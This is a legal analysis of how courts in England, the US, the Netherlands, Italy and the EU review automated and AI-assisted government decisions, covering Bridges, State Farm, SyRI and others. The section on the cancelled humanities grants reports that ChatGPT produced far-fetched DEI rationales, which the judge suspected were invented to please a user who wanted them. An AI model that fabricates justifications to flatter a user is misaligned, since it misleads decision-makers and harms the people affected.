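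From 10 December 2026, agencies must also state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make, or heavily influence, important decisions about people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty can apply to ordinary software and when a person makes the final decision, so it would have covered Robodebt. But Mondaq notes that agencies need only describe the kinds of decision and personal information involved. Under such a duty, the government could have truthfully disclosed in 2016 that it used tax records to identify overpayments, without revealing that the software spread a year's wages evenly over 26 fortnights.

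## How England and the United States adapt their own deferential tests

Like Australian judges, English and American judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. English and American judges still defer mainly on findings of fact and uses of discretion, where predictive models and language models cause the most difficulty.

### Irrationality in English law

The English test comes from a 1947 case in which a cinema company challenged a condition in its licence from Wednesbury's council. The condition barred children under 15 from Sunday performances, even with a parent. The Court of Appeal upheld it. Lord Greene held that judges could set aside a discretionary decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. His example was a school that dismissed a teacher for having red hair. In 1984 Lord Diplock renamed this ground irrationality and reserved it for decisions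 that outrageously defied logic or accepted moral standards.

A decision that fails the Wednesbury test would also be "clearly irrational" in Iacobucci's sense, so Wednesbury and patent unreasonableness are about equally strict. But British Columbia's test also applies to questions of law. If a tribunal there has a privative clause, a judge must accept the tribunal's reading of the law unless it is patently unreasonable. English judges have generally corrected errors of law without deference since a House of Lords ruling in December 1968.

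Judges also now state the English test less dramatically. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes an irrational decision as one outside the range of reasonable responses open to the decision-maker.

Bad reasoning can make a decision irrational too. In 2018 the Law Society, which represents solicitors, challenged a cut in the fees the government paid defence lawyers in cases with a great deal of written evidence. The government had relied on a statistical analysis with serious errors of method, and the High Court set the cut aside. The judges accepted that a challenger may use an expert to prove a technical error that a lay person would miss. The challenge succeeds only if nobody could sensibly deny the error once the expert has explained it. If competent experts could reasonably disagree, the decision stands.

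*Southam* and *Ryan* left unclear whether a defect can be patent if it takes a long time to find. In England, a claim of irrationality could rest on a statistician's evidence that a risk model does no better than chance for rural applicants, however long the analysis took. But a claim fails, much as it would in British Columbia, if it rests on two experts attributing 60% and 30% of a low score to distance when neither has made a mistake.

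The claimant would do better to argue that the ministry took an irrelevant factor into account, which English law treats as a separate ground of review. The factor need only have materially influenced the decision, whereas under British Columbia's Act it must predominate. Since 2015, though, judges have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been much the same without the error.

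The English approach reverses the British Columbia result for two applicants in the earlier benefits example. Distance accounted for only 30% of one applicant's shortfall, but she would have passed without it, so she could win in England. The other applicant would have failed even without distance, which accounted for 60% of his shortfall, so an English court would probably refuse him a remedy. The English approach is better here because it gives a remedy to the person whose result the error changed.

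### What the police did not check in Bridges

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice in Cardiff when South Wales Police scanned faces in the crowd, first before Christmas in 2017 and then at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The software compared each face with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with people's privacy lacked a proper legal basis. The force's data protection assessment was defective because it had assumed that this basis existed. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, the only one of the three points that concerned how well the software worked.

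Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty governs how an authority makes a decision and does not dictate the result. The force had carried out an equality assessment before its trial, but had not considered whether the software might wrongly match women or people from ethnic minorities more often than others. It never tested for this or asked anyone independent to do so.

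The vendor's refusal to reveal its training data did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty to a supplier. An authority has the most power to insist on such information before it signs the contract.

The lower court was reassured that an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. The appeal judges did not think this satisfied the duty, and noted that people also misidentify faces. Their reasoning applies to other systems in which an official checks the output. An officer can reject a single match, but cannot tell from it whether the software makes more mistakes with women.

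Bridges would probably have lost an argument that using the software was irrational. Without the data, his expert could not say whether it was biased, the vendor had offered general assurances, and the lower court had found no firm evidence of bias. A reasonable police force might have gone ahead on that basis. But under the equality duty, the lack of evidence counted against the police, because the appeal judges thought the duty existed to make authorities look for problems they might otherwise overlook.

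The ruling did not establish that the software was biased, and it left the police force free to test the software and keep using it. The equality duty also protects only certain characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, which do not include living two hours from a benefits office.

### Shifting the burden of explanation

Sales suggests a duty that could fill part of this gap. A 1976 House of Lords ruling about schools in Tameside requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information relevant to a decision. Sales thinks this could include reasonably examining the risk that a system is biased. The rural claimant might be able to use this duty because it is not limited to characteristics such as race and sex. But judges normally let the authority decide how much inquiry is enough and intervene only if its choice was irrational, so a ministry that ran a few weak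 tests might satisfy them.

His other proposals concern what a challenger can find out and who bears the burden of proof. English courts seldom order disclosure in judicial review, relying instead on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to give the court a full account of the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. Judges disagree about when this duty begins. For automated decisions, Sales would apply it before the claim starts, because a claimant must show an arguable case to get the court's permission to proceed, and she cannot do that against a system she knows nothing about. Canadian visa applicants faced the same difficulty when they had to show that a tool was relevant before a court would order production. Sales would also have judges extend the three-month time limit more readily.

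Sales suggests, more tentatively, that courts could adjust the standard of review to "the nature and extent of the opacity" in a system, but he does not explain how. Trade secrets and a judge's lack of technical knowledge hardly call for a different standard, since disclosure and expert evidence can largely deal with them. The argument for a stricter standard is strongest when nobody can explain the system, because a deferential judge would be accepting reasoning that no one has seen. But stricter review does little good unless the authority must supply more information or lose the case, since a judge given only a score of 0.38 cannot find the reasons for it by examining it more closely.

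Where there are signs of a systemic problem, Sales thinks courts could shift the burden to the authority, requiring it to explain how its system operates and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case. The authority has this information, and judges already count silence against a party that holds the relevant information. Sales cites a case in which a campaign group said an order to provide security for legal costs would end its case, but did not disclose whether it had supporters who could pay. The Privy Council held that the group had not proved the order would have that effect.

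In the benefits example, a legal clinic might recheck 50 files from each group and find a gap between the groups. That gap would not meet the ordinary burden of proof, but a court might still accept it as a sign of a problem and tell the ministry to check 500 files from each group, which the clinic could never do.

The lecture leaves open how strong the signs must be, and what should happen if the authority honestly tries to explain its system and cannot. On the second question, Sales (2024) had said in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that courts might have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again, but he did not repeat this to the government's lawyers in 2025.

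The burden needs some such consequence, because otherwise an authority with a completely opaque system could say it has no explanation and be no worse off. The presumption would sometimes penalise an authority whose model is accurate but impossible to explain. Courts could limit that harm by applying the presumption only where the challenger has produced some sign of a problem.

An authority may also be able to meet the burden without explaining any individual score. In the 2025 lecture, Sales lists what judges should expect the responsible official to have considered: whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurately the system performs in live use, how important the omitted facts are, and how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction. The benefits ministry could address all four from its own records and tests. It would have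 trouble justifying distance as an input, but that is a fault in the model unrelated to its opacity.

Some of Sales's suggestions help the government. If an authority gave no reasons at the time, he would let it explain an automated decision afterwards more readily than a human one, because giving reasons at the time might slow the system down. This is risky, because an explanation that lawyers and engineers work out after a claim arrives has much the same weakness as a letter that a language model writes to order. Sales recognises the danger and says courts should take particular care where the official responsible for the system cannot explain the result herself.

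He is also reluctant for courts to shut down an expensive system that generally works. An authority may have made thousands of similar decisions before it loses a case, and reopening them all could overwhelm it. He wants judges to give the claimant justice but allow the authority time to repair the system. After Robodebt, people whose cases the government had not yet reopened might have found that delay hard to accept.

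### Cost, competence and systemic review

Judicial review in England is normally quick and relies on written evidence. Judges rarely hear witnesses and admit expert evidence only when they need it. Sales expects challenges to automated systems to require experts on both sides, sometimes with cross-examination, and accepts that this will be expensive and slow. A claimant who has lost a monthly allowance cannot pay for such a case. Lawyers could spread the cost by grouping cases about the same system, but the Administrative Court has no formal process for this. Sales suggests that judges and lawyers identify these cases early and use pilot cases or group litigation.

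Doubts about judges' competence are harder to deal with. In the Law Society case, the court avoided choosing between experts by upholding a decision whenever experts could reasonably disagree about it. This is sensible when judges are not statisticians, but it lets an authority win by finding one competent expert to support it. Shifting the burden to the authority would help somewhat, because its expert would have to explain the system as well as criticise the claimant's evidence, but the court would still have to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

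Sales warns against going much further, and opposes some writers' proposal that courts review whole systems for an unacceptable risk of unfairness. He cites *A*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling whose main judgment he wrote with Lord Burnett. Under that ruling, a court can strike down a policy if it is clear from the outset that it will lead officials to treat a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully, but not merely because it creates a risk. The Supreme Court saw no legal measure of how much risk is too much, thought running administrative systems was the government's job, and doubted that judges were equipped to assess the statistics.

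Australia's averaging rule would fail this test because it required the department to treat an average as though it were fortnightly income. The benefits model is a harder case. It wrongly refuses 12% of rural applicants and 4% of urban ones, but nobody knew these error rates when the ministry adopted it, and a mistaken refusal is not always unlawful. A judge following *A* would probably leave the model in place and consider refusals one at a time, even though the pattern of errors is visible only across many of them.

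Shifting the burden is partly a way to avoid this difficulty. The court would ask the ministry to produce its own figures and justify them, so it would not have to decide for itself that 5% is tolerable and 12% is not. Judges would still face some statistics, and Sales has elsewhere proposed a commission of technical experts that courts could consult on systemic questions. The commission would answer the competence objection better than training judges would, though Parliament would have to create and pay for it.

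### Arbitrary or capricious decisions in the United States

American judges review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". This test sounds as deferential as Wednesbury, but the Supreme Court applied it more strictly in *State Farm* (1983). The highway safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It then withdrew the rule because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, mainly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

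The Court named four errors that normally make a decision arbitrary. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, quote the list and apply it to language models:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence;
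- the decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view can account for it.

The last error is close to *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. The others are easier to prove, and a challenger has to prove only one of them. The benefits claimant could argue that the tribunal ignored the closure of the only large employer in her district, without having to show that the refusal was absurd. American review is therefore closer to *Vavilov* than to patent unreasonableness.

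American courts are also strict about reasons given after a decision. In *Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the decision. It refused to consider whether the Commission could have justified it on another basis, because judges must assess an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Commission later reached the same result with better reasons and won. As under *Vavilov*, an agency could not defend an unexplained score with a later expert analysis, but it could use that analysis in a new decision.

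*Baltimore Gas*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *State Farm*, is a better precedent for agencies that rely on predictions. The nuclear regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful. The Court upheld the assumption and held that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

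A government lawyer might cite *Baltimore Gas* to defend a model that predicts how long someone will need benefits. The comparison is weak if a vendor built the model and nobody at the agency understands it, because the Court was deferring to the regulator's own expertise. It is also weak if the agency has never measured the model's errors, because the regulator in *Baltimore Gas* had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why it thought its assumption acceptable.

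Lower courts have been fairly demanding about models too. As Ascher and Lewis explain, an agency that bases a regulation on a mathematical model has an "affirmative burden" to explain its assumptions and method, and must defend any part that someone challenges. An American agency that writes regulations therefore already bears something like the burden that Sales would place on English authorities.

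Until recently, judges also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under *Chevron* (1984). The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress may still leave an agency some discretion. If an American agency averaged people's incomes as Australia did, a court would decide without deference whether the statute allowed it. *Loper Bright* would not help someone who accepts the agency's reading of the law but says her risk score is wrong.

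### Whether judges should look behind AI-written rules

In 2026, Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, ran a symposium on how the 1946 Act applies to AI. Contributors mostly discussed regulations, which agencies must publish in draft and revise after considering public comments. One reason for the symposium was a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body President Trump created in 2025 to cut spending. Under the plan, AI would help rescind half of all federal regulations. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

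They argue that approving a language model's work in this way would be unlawful for two reasons. First, the agency would have to explain how it chose and instructed the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the output reliable. Second, the agency must itself think about the problem, because the Act allows it to adopt a regulation only "after consideration" of what the public has submitted. A federal appeals court has warned that officials may breach this duty if they rely on badly skewed staff summaries. Relying on a careless AI summary could also breach it.

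Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", though Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has ever met this test. They also suggest, less convincingly, that a model instructed to defend one position might meet it. The legal question is whether the official can change her mind, and she can do so whatever the model has written, although a problem arises if she doesn't read it.

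Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to take much less interest in how an agency wrote a rule. Agencies already use computer models and hire contractors to summarise comments. If the final rule addresses the evidence, the alternatives and the main objections, they think a judge is unlikely to ask about AI's role unless something outside the rule suggests the agency relied on it too heavily. If the rule fails on those points, the judge will strike it down anyway. Robert Diab makes much the same argument about reasons under *Vavilov*. Jones and Ünel add that a judge who already distrusts an agency may be more inclined to rule against it after learning that it used AI.

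Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have judges look more closely where Congress left the agency many value judgments, where AI did substantive work such as drafting the rule, and where the subject affects people's rights or safety. An agency that used AI only to find documents would receive less scrutiny. The proposal resembles Sales's sliding standard, but it depends on what the AI did instead of how opaque it is, which makes it easier for a court to apply. It also calls for closer review when an agency has broad discretion, whereas judges usually defer more in such cases.

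Jones and Ünel's view is the most plausible forecast. A judge cannot vary her scrutiny according to the AI's role if the file does not show that role, and she will rarely look for it when the rule makes sense. Their exception for outside evidence mattered in a lawsuit over humanities grants.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work associated with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The Endowment's staff had rated its grants for links to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no experience of awarding grants, then looked for reasons to cancel those that staff had marked as not applicable.

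McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how Fox used ChatGPT to review grants. Fox gave it the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI", requesting a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term and did not read the applications. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, with the explanation that the latter promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

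Judge McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had invented rationales to please a user who plainly wanted them. Nobody seems to have tested this, though an expert could have rerun the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question, then counted how many answers changed. Many of the original answers may instead be due to the words "at all" in the question.

Michael McDonald, the Endowment's acting chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He told Fox that a grant should continue where the rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and a colleague rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The letters said that the Endowment was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The version quoted in the judgment does not mention ChatGPT or DEI.

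On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds: DOGE had made the decisions although Congress had given it no power over these grants, the government had penalised people for their viewpoints in violation of the First Amendment, and it had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She wrote that DOGE had "blatantly used protected characteristics" to choose which grants to end (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026).

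She did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary or capricious, because Supreme Court orders from 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about grants, and the grantees could get the same remedy on the other grounds. The case is therefore not a precedent that a chatbot's reasons are arbitrary or that an agency may not use a chatbot. If Fox had sorted the descriptions by hand and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, all three violations would remain.

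The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, and IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". She was right to reject the argument, because Fox chose the tool, wrote the question and acted on the answers. If an agency could blame its software for discrimination, it would have a reason to use software it did not understand.

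She also considered whether McDonald, who had signed the decisions, had actually made them. He testified that he had made the final decisions, but she relied on his own email and on evidence that DOGE had overruled him. A court could use the same kinds of evidence to find that an official who signs a model's recommendations has not really made the decisions, though this would be harder to prove without an email admitting it.

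If McMahon had reached the arbitrary-or-capricious claim, the grantees would have had a strong argument. The statute directed the Endowment to support work reflecting the culture of minority communities, so counting that subject against a grant meant relying on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider. Nobody at DOGE had considered the scholarship. The plastics rationale contradicted the description it was supposed to summarise. Some of these cancellations might have failed even under patent unreasonableness, because McDonald could see without an expert that the rationales made no sense.

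But the grantees could make those arguments only because they had the spreadsheets. The government had first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, with no mention of ChatGPT or keyword searches. In December 2025 McMahon found the record incomplete, ordered the government to supplement it, and allowed the grantees to seek evidence from everyone who had taken part. About 3,700 more documents followed, along with sworn testimony from Fox and his colleague. The new documents included Fox's question to ChatGPT and its answers, because he had saved them in a spreadsheet and nobody had deleted it.

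## Courts that required the method itself to be disclosed

Few people who challenge an automated decision will have evidence like Fox's spreadsheet, which the humanities grantees were lucky to have. Courts in the Netherlands and Italy have tried to make challengers less dependent on luck by requiring authorities to disclose how their software reaches a decision. They have treated failure to do so as a legal defect in its own right. A federal judge in Texas reached a similar position based on the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

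### A nitrogen calculator for Dutch farm permits

Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles on Dutch nature reserves and damages habitats that need poor soil. By the government's count, 118 of the country's 162 protected Natura 2000 sites were receiving too much of it. In 2015 ministers started a six-year programme that predicted how much nitrogen levels would drop and allowed businesses to add back part of that reduction. Permit applicants had to calculate the effect of their plans with AERIUS, an official software tool, and officials could grant a permit if some of this allowance was left.

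That December, the province of North Brabant gave permits to six livestock farms near two peat bogs. A local conservation group, the Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged the permits, complaining among other things that outsiders could hardly find out the assumptions behind the programme and AERIUS.

The Raad van State, the country's highest general administrative court, largely accepted that complaint in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). It acknowledged that partly automated decisions can be efficient, but wrote that people who face a "black box" cannot check how an official reached a decision, which puts them at a disadvantage in court. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The material had to allow outsiders or their experts to dispute a decision and a judge to review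 it.

The judges then checked whether the programme met this duty. The government expected average nitrogen deposition to fall by 385 moles per hectare a year between 2012 and 2030. Its new measures accounted for only about 75 of the 385, and the rest depended on existing trends and policies. But the measured concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, although calculated emissions had. The province said the forecast allowed for this. The judges could not tell from the documents how it did, and held that the forecast lacked adequate support.

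They found other, similar gaps. For example, the programme gave out room that farm closures were expected to free up, but nobody could derive the closure rates from the report that the province cited as their source.

The group discovered these problems by comparing a forecast with measurements, and the court by asking for the missing step, so nobody had to read any code. The forecast would probably have survived review for patent unreasonableness, because it came from national research institutes and was at least some evidence.

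The court was strict partly because EU nature law allows officials to permit a project only if no reasonable doubt remains that it will leave the site unharmed. Benefits agencies do not have to meet that standard. However, the Dutch Supreme Court extended the duty to disclose beyond nature law in 2018, when it applied much the same reasoning to automated home valuations used for tax.

The 2017 ruling left the permits in place, and farmers could keep using them at their own risk. The Raad van State told the ministers to repair the defects, which it thought they probably could, and suspended the appeals while it asked the EU Court of Justice whether the programme complied with EU law. About 200 similar cases were already before the Raad van State. In May 2019, after the EU court had answered, the Raad van State held that officials could not use the programme to authorise activities at all,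 because it allocated room for them in advance based on improvements that were not certain. This ruling concerned the programme's substance, so better publication could not have changed the outcome.

### Teachers posted by algorithm in Italy

A 2015 law let Italy's education ministry hire large numbers of teachers at once, and the ministry used software to decide where they would work. Candidates ranked all the country's provinces by preference, and the law required the ministry to consider them in that order. The software nevertheless assigned a group of secondary school teachers from the Bari area to distant provinces and to subjects and levels they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of recruitment, teachers who ranked below them got jobs in their home province.

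The teachers lost in the lower court, but Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled in their favour in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges thought the state should generally be encouraged to automate the sorting of many applications by objective criteria, partly because this leaves less room for a careless or dishonest official. But they regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematics, and held it to the same legal requirements as any other rule.

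People must therefore be able to learn who designed the algorithm, how it was designed, what data it uses and what priorities it applies. The authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The court may review all of this, including whether the data is accurate and whether the rule is logical and reasonable.

The ministry had not explained how its software allocated the posts, and the judges held that this alone invalidated the procedure. They added that the results looked irrational and seemed to conflict with the order of preferences in the law. An interim order in 2017 had already required the ministry to search again for suitable local posts without relying on the software, and the final judgment let the teachers keep those posts.

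Because the teachers had also shown that the results probably broke the law, it was not clear how much the secrecy mattered by itself. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) settled that question in a dispute about teacher transfers in 2016. The ministry argued that its algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own directives, but the court said the ministry had assumed this and needed to prove it. The court dismissed the ministry's appeal because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, even though this time the teachers had not proved individual breaches of the law.

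The Italian judges also rejected the argument that suppliers need to keep their software confidential. In their view, a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. In *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal was more sympathetic to the vendor, but it also refused to treat commercial secrecy as an excuse for the police. The Italian court put the burden of explanation on the ministry from the start, whereas Sales would shift it to an English authority only if there were signs of a systemic problem.

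Drawing on EU law, the court also required that the algorithm not discriminate and that a person be able to check its output and confirm or reject it. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, give a reason to doubt that human checking will achieve much. An official who wanted to investigate a case afresh might have to search every relevant database by hand, and she would seldom have the time. Having to justify the extra work would discourage her further. Galetta and Hofmann put more weight on detailed reasons for decisions, especially about the information and data behind them, since an official cannot check a result properly without knowing what went into it.

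The two Italian judgments differ on discretion, which matters for predictive models. In the first, the judges said that a program must leave the computer no discretion and give a definite answer for every possible case. In the second, they saw no reason to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. Authorities may therefore use software for decisions that are much harder to translate into a legal rule than a list of preferred provinces.

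### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the Texas average, and the district could end a teacher's employment over low scores. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the results. The teachers' expert testified, without contradiction, that a score could not be verified without the company's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because changing one score could alter the others.

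Several teachers and their union sued. Under the US Constitution, a state body must follow a fair procedure, known as due process, to take away a job to which someone is legally entitled. In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that the district had scored them correctly.

Smith did dismiss a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to be constitutional. The district needed only a rational connection between the scores and its legitimate aim of having good teachers, and even a crude measure can pass that test. The secret system survived a very deferential review of its substance but was at serious risk of failing on procedure. The same might happen to a British Columbia tribunal that relied on a secret score, because the patent unreasonableness standard does not apply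 to questions of fairness.

Smith did not think the Constitution required the company to give up its trade secrets. If an agency's secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, he wrote, the court should overturn the agency's policy and leave the secrets alone. This seems sensible, because the burden of finding another way to dismiss people then falls on the district, which chose to buy a product it could not explain.

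The district settled the claim before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to use such scores to terminate teachers' contracts as long as the teachers could not verify them. It also paid $237,000 towards their legal costs.

### Explaining a credit score under EU law

A teacher who received the full EVAAS equations might still not know why her score was low. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a private credit decision, not a government one. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found that she might not be able to pay. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Austrian court that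 referred the case, the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was particularly good.

The EU judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. They suggested that the agency might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

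The agency could not refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much the woman could see. The judges also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever a business secret is at stake. The agency cannot decide for itself what counts as a secret, though it gets more protection than a supplier does in Italy.

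Public authorities have to follow the GDPR too, so a benefits claimant could use the ruling if software decided her case. She might be able to use it even if an official signed the refusal. In a 2023 case about another credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. She would get only information, though. Unlike the Consiglio di Stato, the court did not say that a public decision is invalid if the explanation is missing.

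Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover. It is also a legal right, whereas Canada's federal Directive on automated decisions is only government policy.

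Under the AI Act's original timetable, the right to an explanation in Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for benefits and similar uses. The proposal covered the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. If such a postponement applies, an agency can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, and a claimant can answer that the right to an explanation is already in force. Until December 2027, claimants would be safer relying on the GDPR if their case fits it.

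Article 86 was not in the Commission's first draft of the Act. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a paper on that draft, concluded that neither the draft nor EU data protection law resolved what the general duty to give reasons requires of EU bodies that use AI. The final text is an improvement, but it does not specify how much detail a "meaningful" explanation needs or what happens to a decision if nobody can provide one.

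### What disclosure yields for a trained model

Disclosure works well when the code contains the legal rule. If the Italian ministry's program filled posts one province at a time instead of going through each teacher's list, a programmer could find that instruction and a judge could compare it with the law. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give a transparency organisation the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. BOSCO applies fixed conditions, so a programmer can check each one against the regulations.

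Disclosing the benefits model in the earlier example would be much less informative. Suppose the model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree contains 31 yes-or-no questions, applies five of them to any one claimant, and then raises or lowers her score by a small amount. The program that runs the trees might be only 20 lines long and would reveal almost nothing. The trees contain 15,500 readable questions, such as whether she lives more than 60 kilometres from an office. But because 2,500 of these apply to her and her score is the sum of 500 small amounts, a judge could read every line and still not know why she scored 0.38.

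The Dutch rule would help a rural claimant more than a right to the code would, because it covers choices and assumptions. The model's defect is that its designers chose to treat the end of payments as the end of a need, and the ministry could state that choice in one sentence of its documentation. The claimant would then see what was wrong with the model, and neither she nor the court would have to understand any individual score. This assumes that somebody wrote the choice down. If a vendor made it and never told the ministry, a court would have to do what Smith suggested and stop the ministry from using the score.

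She could ask for the kind of explanation of her own score that the EU court suggested. The ministry would rerun the model with different data and might tell her that she would have scored 0.56, and received the allowance, if she had lived near an office, which would expose the irrelevant factor. But it might instead tell her that she would have scored 0.53 with a steadier work history, which could be equally true and would sound reasonable. The method is not much use to her unless she can choose which facts to change.

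della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, compares how lawyers from several European countries, the United States and China expect their legal systems to handle two invented cases. In one, a high-ranking teacher called Caio gets a distant school while lower-ranked colleagues get their first choice, and the authority refuses him the algorithm's source code. In the other, a city feeds its plans and the responses to a public consultation into a language model that belongs to an outside company. The city adopts the model's new bus routes unchanged, and a woman who had asked to keep her local stop finds that it has moved 900 metres away.

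European legal systems would mostly give Caio access to the code, and Estonia already publishes such code online. In the United States and China, intellectual property could prevent access. Access would not necessarily get him the job, however. In Germany he would have to prove that the other teacher was less suitable, and a court would normally send the decision back to the authority.

The experts' answers diverge much more on the bus stop:

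- In the Netherlands, the model's inability to explain its plan conflicts with the authority's duty to give reasons, so the woman could challenge the plan as arbitrary. della Cananea expects a similar outcome in the United States.
- Italian judges could review both how the system was built and whether the result is rational.
- In England she would have to meet the high threshold for irrationality, though the city would struggle to show that it had considered what people said in the consultation.
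- A German court might find that there is no single best bus network, and that planning law protects the community's interests and not hers. In Austria she would have no remedy in court.

Legal systems thus agree most about access to code, which would do little for the woman at the bus stop because it would show how the language model generates text but wouldn't explain why her stop moved. A human planner's comparison of the old and new routes would help her, and the American and Dutch approaches at least pressure the city to produce one.

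Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, objects that courts should not ask how a model works. When an official makes a decision, the law requires a legal basis that the person affected can challenge, not a description of what happened in the official's brain. He would hold software to the same standard. He proposes that a caseworker and a system each draft a decision, and that a senior official choose the more convincing draft without knowing who wrote it.

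He is right that a list of the model's weights would be a poor substitute for legal reasons. But he describes boilerplate refusals as normal practice and admits that his approach could entrench them. Canadian judges set aside such refusals in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*. His blind test would also favour the better-written draft, and language models can write well whether or not their reasons are sound. A hidden error in a model affects everyone's files, not just those handled by one caseworker with a private prejudice. A refusal could cite the correct section of the benefits statute and respond to the claimant's points even if the model marked down every rural applicant.

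The second Italian judgment required the ministry to explain the instructions it gave and how the software operated, but only so far as it could reconstruct this from what people had done to set up or control the system. An authority with an opaque model could try to use this wording to argue that it has explained everything anyone can. But the Consiglio di Stato also held that the impossibility of understanding the result is a defect in itself. Read literally, that bars any model whose results nobody can explain, however accurate it is. The judges were dealing with a program that sorted teachers, and may not have meant to go so far.

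Later courts have come close to deciding how much a government must explain about a trained model, but have not had to. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, saying that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It denied that the system learned from data, but the judges could not check this because they had not seen the model. They held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because it was too opaque to verify. Because the government had kept everything secret, the court did not have to decide how much explanation would have been enough.

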